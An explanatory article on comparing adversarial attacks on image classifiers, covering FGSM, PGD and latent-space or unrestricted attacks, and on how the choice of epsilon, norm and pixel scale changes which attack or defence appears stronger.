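# Comparing unrestricted adversarial attacks with FGSM and PGD: how to measure perturbation size across pixel and latent spaces

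## Background: adversarial examples, FGSM, PGD and latent spaces

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person would still give it the original label. An adversarial attack is a procedure for making such inputs, and the perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers use attacks mostly to test how robust a classifier is. The best-known attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), are pixel-bounded, meaning they change pixel values directly and keep the change within a stated limit. Unrestricted attacks have no such limit and may recolour, reshape or regenerate the image, often using a generative model, a network that produces images from numerical codes. Papers regularly rank both kinds of attack by how often they fool a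 classifier, even though the sizes of their changes are measured in different units.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that would make a network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found a hard-to-see perturbation for every sample they tried. Such perturbations made AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, label various photographs as ostriches.

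That search requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it. An attacker without that access can try a transfer attack, which involves building the examples on a surrogate model they control and submitting them to the target. Transfer attacks rely on transferability, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines as the ability of examples crafted for one model to mislead others with different architectures and training data. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier observed it among small networks for handwritten digits. Examples that fooled one network every time fooled a wider one in 6.6% of cases, while examples built on the wider network fooled the narrower one in 20.3%. Random noise of larger average size fooled neither network.

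Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model fails. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) defines success in the two usual ways. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model picks any class other than the original, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model picks the class the attacker chose. Papers on defences tend to report the model's accuracy under attack instead.

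### The size of a perturbation in pixels

A norm turns a list of changes into a single number. For example, a grey image of three pixels might have the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), where 0 is black and 1 is white. If we add the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0), its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04, the largest change to any pixel, ignoring the sign. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05. If the perturbation is (0.04, −0.04, 0.04) instead, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.07 because it includes the changes to all three pixels. The difference can be much larger in images with many pixels. If all n values in an image change by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm is √n times the ℓ∞ norm. For a 256 × 256 colour image, with three values per pixel, that factor is about 443.

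Epsilon (ε) is the largest perturbation size an attack may use. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) describe the usual setup, in which the adversary sees the model and the test image, then may add any perturbation that keeps the result within a ball of radius ε around that image. They mark the radius with a subscript for the norm, which is worth copying, but drop the subscript when the norm is clear from context. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a box, because each pixel can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. The common setting ε = 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.03 when pixels run from 0 to 1.

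### FGSM and PGD

Image classifiers learn by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the right label. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. FGSM holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to push it up:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel's value increased. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate. Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel image is (2.0, −0.1, 0.5) and ε is 0.04. The signs are plus, minus, plus, and the attacked image is (0.54, 0.16, 0.84). The second pixel hardly affects the loss, but it changes as much as the first because changing it too doesn't increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

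Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the formula by treating the loss as linear near the image. If the loss were exactly linear, the example above would raise it by 0.04 × (2.0 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.104, the most any perturbation in the box could achieve. They also used linearity to explain why tiny changes have such large effects. For a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst perturbation shifts the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the bound ε stays the same.

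FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear model. For a deep network it is an approximation, though often a good one. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, it made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested FGSM's linearity assumption directly and found networks significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

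PGD replaces the one large step with many small ones and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it, which for an ℓ∞ box means clipping each pixel. The version in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) also clips to the valid pixel range and starts from a random point near the image instead of the image itself.

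With α = 0.02, and starting from the original image for simplicity, PGD's first step moves the same three pixels to (0.52, 0.18, 0.82). If the gradient for the second pixel changes sign there, the next step gives (0.54, 0.20, 0.84). A third step would move the first and last pixels to 0.56 and 0.86, so the projection returns them to 0.54 and 0.84, while the second pixel moves to 0.22. FGSM set the second pixel to 0.16 because it used only the gradient at the original image. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, and random restarts let it search from several starting points and keep the best result.

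Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared FGSM and PGD on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under white-box attack at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

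FGSM and PGD are easy to compare because both choose from the same box around the same images and attack the same network. The difference between 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD therefore comes from how well each attack searches that box. PGD was stronger in this white-box setting, but not when Mądry and colleagues built the examples on a normally trained copy of the network and transferred them. Accuracy was then 85.6% under FGSM and 86.0% under 7-step PGD, so FGSM was very slightly more effective.

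An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted. In the same figures, an accuracy of 45.8% means the network misclassified 54.2% of all images under attack, but it had already misclassified 12.7% before the attack. If only the images it originally classified correctly are counted, the success rate falls to about 48%, assuming the attack corrected none of the original errors.

Adversarial training, the method behind that network's resistance, trains a model on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into training and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which an inner search finds the perturbation in the box that most raises the loss, and an outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. The inner search has to be good, since networks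 they trained on FGSM examples at large ε learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

### Latent codes and the basic latent attack

A latent attack changes an image's latent code rather than changing its pixels directly. An encoder network turns an image x into a latent code z, a list of numbers that describes the image and is usually much shorter than its list of pixel values. A decoder network turns a code back into an image. The latent space is the space of all such codes. For instance, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) encoded each 784-pixel digit image as 64 numbers in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*.

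Several kinds of generative model can supply the encoder and decoder. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns both together, and attacks often use the VAE in the image generator Stable Diffusion. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that serves as the decoder, but often has no encoder. The attacker must then train one separately or search for a latent code whose output resembles the image, a task known as GAN inversion. With either model, the decoded image differs somewhat from the original even before an attack. This reconstruction error alone can fool classifiers. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, passed images through the Stable Diffusion VAE without attacking them and recorded an average success rate of 10.2%. Normalizing flows avoid this error because their decoder exactly inverts their encoder.

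The attack itself is a short loop, and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the same sequence of encoder, perturbed code and decoder as the general pattern:

1. Encode the image: z = E(x).
2. Decode the current code, give the result to the classifier f, and compute the loss.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the decoder to the code, and step uphill: z ← z + η · ∇_z L(f(D(z)), y).
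4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then decode the final code into the attacked image D(z).

The loop resembles PGD but has no projection step. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, ran it in this form for 30 iterations with a step size η of 0.005. Goldwasser and Hooker, who want to explain a classifier's decisions rather than attack it, stop once the prediction reaches their target value, however far the latent code has moved.

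Others do limit the perturbation, either in latent space or on the decoded image. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) applies PGD to latent codes, with a random start, a step size and a projection onto a ball of radius ε. It keeps PGD's symbol ε, but uses it for a distance between latent codes. Shaar and colleagues limit the decoded image with a penalty that grows once a pixel has moved by more than 16/255. They chose not to clip the latent code because clipping it has "no principled correspondence" to an ℓ∞ bound on pixels. Their penalty is soft, so the attack can exceed 16/255 if the gain in loss outweighs the penalty.

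### Two success rates side by side

Under the 20-step PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 8/255, their network misclassified 54.2% of images. Shaar and colleagues moved a latent code with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, using a step size of 0.1 for 150 steps. They report an average success rate of 89.9% for examples built on one surrogate. These rates are not enough to show that the latent attack is stronger, because the tests differed. The PGD figure comes from a white-box attack on a network hardened by adversarial training. The latent figure comes from a transfer test on ordinary ImageNet classifiers and is an average over nine models, including the surrogate itself at 100%.

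Some papers report latent and pixel attacks in the same table. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) compare their latent attack with published PGD results on adversarially trained classifiers. Their attack succeeded about 50% of the time on MNIST, compared with 10.4% for PGD at ε = 0.3, and about 80% of the time on photographs of house numbers, compared with 20.5% for PGD at ε = 0.03. On faces, PGD succeeded more often, at 59.9% compared with about 46%. They warn in the text that the PGD results are "not comparable to ours", because a larger ε gives visible noise while a larger latent change gives a different but still realistic image.

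Running both attacks on the same images and model, with the same access and the same rule for counting successes, would remove much of the difficulty in comparing their success rates. The rates would still not be comparable, because the two perturbation sizes measure different things. The 8/255 limits how far any pixel can end up from its original value. The 0.1 sets the length of a step in latent space, but does not determine how far the latent code ends up from its starting point or how much the image changes.

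## What epsilon fixes, and how its value decides the verdict

An ℓ∞ bound limits how far each colour value can move, but it doesn't guarantee that people will miss the change or would still give the image its original label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, describes these as assumptions. Whether they hold depends on ε and on the images. With pixels on a 0–1 scale, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey.

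Another way to judge ε is to compare it with the distance between real images of different classes. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that the closest such pair in ℓ∞ was 0.88 apart in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. With ε = 0.07, an attacker could therefore turn at least one traffic sign image into a real photograph of a different sign. A classifier already can't be fully robust on both images at half that distance, because the ε-boxes around them meet and it can't give the shared point both labels. The usual ε of 8/255 (about 0.031) is just below half the distance for the traffic signs (0.035) and well below it for CIFAR-10 (about 0.135). These figures describe the closest pairs, and most images are farther from any image of another class.

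Nobody seems to have derived the usual values from anything like this. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous reason for the common ℓ∞ value of 0.03 and found none. The usual rationale is that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the bound, but they point out that other values would also meet this condition.

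### Pixel scales

The number written for ε depends on the software's pixel scale. Image files use whole levels from 0 to 255, most attack code uses 0 to 1, and many image generators use −1 to 1. Classifiers often also standardise their inputs by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. The table shows how to write a bound of 8 levels on each scale, and what happens if someone enters 8/255 without converting it.

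| Pixel scale | Correct ε for 8 levels | Levels allowed if ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 4 |
| Divided by a standard deviation of 0.225 | 0.139 | 1.8 |

The mistake in the last row is the easiest to miss, because the attack still runs normally. But it has less than a quarter of its intended budget, so PGD looks weak next to any rival. The opposite mistake, entering ε = 8 for pixels between 0 and 1, removes the limit. Standardising also has a smaller effect. Each colour channel has its own standard deviation, so one ε allows slightly different changes to red, green and blue.

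Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) use three conventions for ε in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. They set it to 20, evidently on the 0–255 scale, for their own pixel attacks, to 4/255 for a PGD baseline, and to 3.5 for an attack on image style. The style attack encodes the image, rescales the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel, and decodes the result. Its ε is the largest factor by which it may multiply or divide these statistics, so ε = 1 allows no change.

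Liu and colleagues score an attack by multiplying its success rate by the average of 1/ε over its successful examples, so the score depends on the units of ε. The best pixel attack fooled the target on 82.5% of images and scored 10.72%, while the best style attack fooled it on 58.3% and scored 31.32%. If they had written the pixel ε on the 0–1 scale, every pixel 1/ε would have been 255 times larger and the pixel attack would have scored about 2,734%. They compare each attack only with a fixed-ε version of itself, which uses the same unit, but comparing the pixel and style rows of their table would mix units.

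### Converting an ℓ∞ bound into ℓ2

With the pixel scale settled, an ℓ∞ bound also limits the ℓ2 norm. Suppose an image has d values and each changes by at most ε. Each squared change is then at most ε², so

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d · ε²) = ε√d.

A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072 values and √d is about 55.4, so ε = 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528, √d is about 388, and the limit is about 12.2. The same ε therefore allows seven times as much ℓ2 distance on the larger image. FGSM comes close to the limit because it moves nearly every value by the full ε, though it falls short where a pixel is already black or white and can't go further.

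An ℓ2 bound lets a single value change by as much as the bound itself if no other value changes. For example, an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 lets one value change by 0.5, about sixteen times what an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows.

The bounds currently used for different norms are not equivalent. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference values for AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that has become the standard test. The table also lists the largest norms a perturbation can have within each ℓ∞ bound, assuming 224 × 224 inputs for ImageNet. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

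| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ reference ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 reference ε | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 reference ε | 12 | 40 |
| Largest ℓ2 norm inside the ℓ∞ box | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Largest ℓ1 norm inside the ℓ∞ box | 96 | 2,361 |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the maximum the ℓ∞ test allows has about three and a half times the ℓ2 norm allowed by the ℓ2 test, and eight times the ℓ1 norm allowed by the ℓ1 test. But the ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests allow large changes to a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ test forbids.

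### Two pixel norms can disagree

The choice of norm changes which model looks more robust. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 defence trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and measured 66.5% accuracy at the reference epsilon for ℓ∞, but 9.1% at the one for ℓ1. A defence trained against ℓ1 perturbations had 35.5% accuracy at the ℓ∞ value and 52.0% at the ℓ1 value.

Even for linear classifiers, no fixed factor converts perturbation sizes from one norm to another. Risse and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with weights w, the smallest successful perturbation in ℓ2 is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the smallest in ℓ∞. That ratio is √d if all the weights have the same magnitude, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero. They also construct two linear classifiers, one of which is more robust in ℓ∞ at every perturbation size, while in ℓ2 which one is more robust depends on the size.

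The ranking of attacks can change in the same way, as *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) showed. Mądry's group had released an adversarially trained MNIST network and invited others to attack it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit. They compared PGD with the elastic-net attack, which searches for a misclassified image while penalising both the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm of the change. The elastic-net attack also has a confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed the others. Sharma and Chen used 1,000 test images to generate examples with both attacks on three undefended networks, then transferred the examples to the defended one.

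They ran PGD at every ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and reported the lowest ε at which PGD reached its highest success rate. For untargeted attacks, that was 0.8. The norms below are averages over successful examples.

| Untargeted attack | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
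| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |

When PGD and the elastic-net attack are matched on average ℓ∞ distance, at 0.80, PGD succeeds 99.9% of the time and the elastic-net attack 39.9%. When they are matched on success rate, at nearly 100%, the elastic-net attack needs less than half the ℓ2 distance that PGD does and about a fifth of the ℓ1 distance. Both comparisons use the same attacks, images and target network, and differ only in which quantity is matched.

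Sharma and Chen also think the elastic-net examples look better, and they print examples side by side, but they didn't test this with viewers. Their case against PGD at ε = 0.8 is stronger, because that is well past 0.5, where an attacker can erase the digit. They also thought that high values of ε seemed to turn a 1 into a 3. Carlini and colleagues found that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, and PGD's average distance was 13.27. Many of PGD's images may therefore have lost their labels, in which case we can learn little about the network from the 99.9% success rate.

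At the competition's limit of 0.3, PGD rarely transferred, although its noise was already easy to see. Sharma and Chen also tried to train the network for larger bounds. Its accuracy under attack was 91.1% when they trained it at 0.3 but 11.35% at 0.4. Exactly 11.35% of the images in the MNIST test set are 1s, so the network was presumably classifying every image as a 1.

None of this breaks the original defence, whose robustness claim covers only perturbations up to 0.3 in ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues cite the study as useful work that deliberately tests a defence outside its stated limits. The study shows that the network is vulnerable to changes the bound excludes, which is the most an unrestricted attack can show about a pixel-bounded defence.

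### Fixed epsilon and smallest epsilon

A test can fix ε and count successes, or find the smallest ε that works for each image. *AttackBench* (2024) calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks:

- Fixed budget: raise the loss as far as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: make ‖δ‖ as small as possible, subject to the model getting x + δ wrong.

PGD is a fixed-budget attack that keeps raising the loss after the model has already failed, so the distance it travels at ε = 8/255 is a poor measure of the distance it needed. Comparing its average distance with that of a latent attack that stops at the first wrong answer would penalise PGD for using its allotted budget.

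Recording the smallest successful ε for each image is more informative than reporting success at a single ε, because it gives the success rate at every bound. Suppose attack A needs 1, 2, 6, 12 and 15 levels to fool a model on five images, while attack B needs 4, 5, 5, 7 and 7. At ε = 3 levels, A succeeds on 40% of the images and B on none. At ε = 8, A succeeds on 60% and B on all five. A would therefore look stronger in a test at ε = 3 alone, and B in a test at ε = 8 alone. The two tests measure different points on the attacks' success–distance curves, which plot success rate against ε.

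To draw such a curve for PGD, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) runs a binary search on ε for each image. For example, if PGD succeeds at 8 levels, the next value tested is 4, and if it fails at 4, the next is 6. The result is an upper limit on the smallest perturbation, because a better search might have found a smaller one.

The smallest ε that succeeds varies widely between images, and an attacker can exploit this. Liu and colleagues divide a maximum ε into five equal steps and stop at the first step where a separate validation model loses enough confidence in the right answer. With the average of 1/ε held equal, this raised the success rate of a pixel-space attack by up to 16 percentage points over using the same ε for every image. The basic attack was the same in both cases, so a comparison between a fixed-ε attack and one that adapts ε to each image partly measures how they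 set ε.

Published rankings do reverse when ε changes, though the best evidence concerns defences rather than attacks. Risse and colleagues measured the error of several CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attack at three common values of ε, with lower error indicating a better defence.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
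| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at ε = 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, although only by one percentage point. Risse and colleagues also prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse arbitrarily often as ε changes. For any two finite sets of ε values with none in common, they can construct data and two classifiers so that the first wins throughout one set and the second wins throughout the other. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for a single ε.

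The ranking of defences can still depend on the choice of ε. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack over a range of ε values, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under ℓ∞. But some pairs of defences stay in the same order. One of their CIFAR-10 defences was less robust than another at every ℓ∞ perturbation size. A ranking at a single ε may therefore hold at other values, but the results at that ε alone don't show whether it does.

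### A latent attack against PGD

These points affect how to read Upadhyay and Mukherjee's comparison of their latent attack with 20-step PGD. The table lists the attacks' success rates alongside the rate that random guessing would produce if the classes were equally common.

| Dataset | Latent attack | PGD | PGD's ε | Errors from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 50% | 10.4% | 0.3 | 90% |
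| SVHN house numbers | about 80% | 20.5% | 0.03 | 90% |
| CelebA faces, by gender | about 46% | 59.9% | 0.03 | 50% |

Each row lists PGD's success rate at a single epsilon and the latent attack's success rate without a pixel distance. Which attack wins therefore depends on the epsilon chosen for PGD.

On MNIST, a larger ε would have reversed the result. At 0.5 the attacker can replace every digit with grey, so a competent attack should reduce a ten-class model to guessing and succeed about 90% of the time. If PGD searches well enough, its success rate must therefore pass the latent attack's 50% somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Sharma and Chen's sweep supports this. PGD reached 99.9% at 0.8 against a network of the same design, even though it attacked by transfer, which is normally harder than attacking with full access.

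The same ceiling applies to SVHN, so there too PGD should pass the latent attack's 80% somewhere below 0.5. Nobody swept ε for this comparison, so the crossing point is unknown and could be much lower. Risse and colleagues, using different photographs and a smaller network, found that the adversarially trained model's error rose from 38% to 92% as ε increased from 1/255 to 8/255.

With ε = 0, PGD changes nothing and succeeds only where the classifier was already wrong, which for Upadhyay and Mukherjee's CelebA classifier was 4% of the time. PGD's success rate rises from about 4% to 59.9% at ε = 0.03, so at some smaller ε it would have been below the latent attack's 46%, and the latent attack would have won all three rows.

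Upadhyay and Mukherjee call the figures not comparable because a larger ε makes PGD's noise visible. That is a good reason not to run PGD at 0.5 and conclude that it is the better attack, but it doesn't make 0.3 and 0.03 the fair values, because the latent attack was not held to them. Its loss penalises pixel distance and structural differences from the original but limits neither, and the paper doesn't report how far the pixels moved. Thickening a digit's stroke turns black pixels white, a change of nearly 1 in ℓ∞.

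The latent attack also has its own size setting, a pair of weights that control how much of the original code and how much of an added vector go into the decoded image. On MNIST, the classifier's accuracy under attack was about 70% with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and about 50% with weights of 0 and 1. The second result matches the headline success rate. Weights of 0 and 1 give the original code no direct weight in the sum, although the network that generates the added vector still receives it. With the milder weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the latent attack's lead over PGD shrinks from about 40 percentage points to about 20.

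A more basic problem is that the PGD figures come from other publications, since a note in the paper marks them as the "best public results". Those publications may have used classifiers with different training and clean accuracy from the ones Upadhyay and Mukherjee attacked, and may have counted successes differently. On SVHN, Upadhyay and Mukherjee's classifier was wrong on 13.6% of unattacked images, and counting those images as successes could add several percentage points to an attack's rate. Running PGD on the same classifiers would have removed these doubts, and testing a range of ε values would have shown where the two attacks' success rates cross.

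### Weak baselines and trivial successes

Rerunning PGD helps only if it is done properly. FGSM alone is not an adequate substitute, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only attack. Some defences withstand FGSM almost perfectly because the gradient at the original image has become useless, even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

Whether a latent attack appears stronger than a pixel attack can depend on which pixel attack is the baseline. A hypothetical latent attack that left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 50% accuracy would beat FGSM, which left it with 56.1%, and lose to 20-step PGD, which left it with 45.8%.

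Too few steps weaken PGD in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't change. They say that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one level each. Twenty steps may be enough for a given network, but a paper should show that they are, and it should give PGD and the attack it is compared with similar amounts of computation.

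The step size also has to suit ε. Mądry's MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, so no pixel can move more than 0.4 from its starting point, which is enough for a bound of 0.3. If ε were raised to 0.8 with the same steps, the attack could not reach most of the added range, and its success rate might level off in a way that looked like robustness. Sharma and Chen avoided this by setting each step to 2ε/40, so that a pixel could cross the full range from −ε to +ε at any ε.

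With a very small ε, every attack looks weak because accuracy barely drops below its clean level, while a very large ε makes success trivial. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) notes that attacks are easier to compare when accuracy is between these extremes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets the smallest and largest ε for each attack partly by their effect on adversarially trained models.

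Liang and colleagues found that one proposed bound is too large. An earlier study had suggested ε = 0.5 for a distance computed from a network's internal features instead of pixels. Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest successful distance for each of 85 ImageNet images, using a model trained to resist this kind of attack, and found one well below 0.5 every time. Any competent attack should therefore succeed on 100% of these images at 0.5, and differences between attacks at that bound only show which searches are failing.

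They also think the usual ℓ1 bound of 12 on CIFAR-10 is far too large, but whether it is depends on the model. In the AutoAttack results of Scionis and colleagues, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 defences at that bound ranged from 0%, where the test is uninformative, to 52.0%, where it is demanding.

A large ε is still useful for checking that an attack works at all. Success should rise as the bound grows and eventually reach 100%. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) applies this check to a defence reported to keep attack success below 15% even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. For that to be true, the model would have to classify images by their borders. Carlini took this as a sign that the original attacks were faulty, and with better ones cut the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

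For attacks without a bound, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance needed to fool the model instead of the success rate, which should always be 100%. They suggest summarizing that distance by its mean or median. Another option is to choose a threshold afterwards and count the attack as failed on every example beyond it. Upadhyay and Mukherjee's attack has no pixel bound, and its 50% success rate on MNIST reflects the limits of its decoder, its penalties and its search. Applying either recommendation to a latent attack requires first choosing which distance to measure.

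## What unrestricted and semantic attacks leave free

Unrestricted attacks have no norm bound on the pixels, but each has settings that limit how much it can change the image. Semantic attacks are unrestricted attacks that alter something meaningful, such as an object's colour or texture.

### A definition and its hard cases

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give an exact definition. It starts from an image x that has one correct label, which the model f gets right. The attacker turns x into x' by a transformation that no norm bound on the pixels limits. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

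1. People keep the label. The label they most often give x' is the one they most often give x.
2. The model errs, so f(x') differs from that label.
3. The change doesn't stand out: |E[R(x')] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ. Here R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a chosen tolerance.

Fazlija and colleagues use Δ = 0.2. They average ratings over images as well as people, so condition 3 applies to a batch of attacked images rather than to each image. Suppose nine in ten attacked images get the same rating as real photographs, and the tenth looks 1.5 points more modified. The averages then differ by 0.15, so the batch passes despite containing obvious fakes. The attacked images are compared with the original dataset because ImageNet's older photographs can already look odd. An attack that made them look much less modified than the originals would also fail, since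 the condition uses the absolute difference.

Fazlija and colleagues count an attack bounded only in latent space as unrestricted, because such a bound helps keep the image realistic without keeping its pixels close to the original. They are less clear about attacks limited by a perceptual metric, which scores how different two images look. Their literature review lists these attacks as restricted, although the wording of the definition would make them unrestricted. Chen, Gao and colleagues list them as unrestricted in *AdvDiffuser*.

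Images generated from scratch are a harder case because they have no original, and so no perturbation size in any norm and no place on a success–distance curve. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a GAN to generate images of a requested class, then searched its latent space for images that a classifier misclassified. They count as adversarial any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently, including PGD examples that keep their label and untouched photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Fazlija and colleagues exclude images made from scratch because conditions 1 and 3 both need an original.

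Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly solve this problem in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. They generate images from a text prompt, and for each attacked image they also run the generator without the attack from the same intermediate point. The unattacked image then serves as the reference for the attacked one.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) recoloured a photograph of a car until a classifier took it for a tench, a fish. The grey road had turned blue, but the car was still plainly visible. This image meets conditions 1 and 2, but a batch of such images would probably fail condition 3. Even so, a model that mistakes a car for a fish because of the road has an obvious fault. The first two conditions therefore seem enough for testing a classifier, while condition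 3 suits an attacker who must go unnoticed.

An attack that changes what the object is fails condition 1, but the classifier's output alone doesn't show this. If an attack turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 and the classifier outputs 8, scoring against the original label counts the attack as a success, even though the classifier is right. An attack can also remove content without changing the correct label. In an example from *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attack removed a woman from a photograph of her sitting in a sled. "Sled" could still be a correct label for the result, but "person" might not be.

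The definition also doesn't specify how wrong an answer has to be. ImageNet has separate labels for the great white shark and the tiger shark, and Hu and colleagues think confusing the two is too easy to count as a success. They built a second test in which the classifier's answer must fall outside a broader category that includes the correct label. With one surrogate network and the same attack settings, the success rate was 62.0% on the ordinary labels and 47.9% on the broader ones.

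### Where an attack searches and where it has a limit

The term "latent attack" describes where an attack searches, not where its size has a limit. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Limit on pixel distance | Limit on latent or feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Searches pixels | PGD | PGD with an LPIPS limit |
| Searches a latent space | Latent Transfer Attack | Adversarial Content Attack |

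LPIPS is a perceptual metric that compares the features a trained network computes from two images. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe an attack by Laidlaw and colleagues that runs PGD with LPIPS in place of a pixel norm. Conversely, the Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues adjusts a latent code but penalises pixel changes larger than 16/255. The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), searches in latent space and bounds the perturbation there too.

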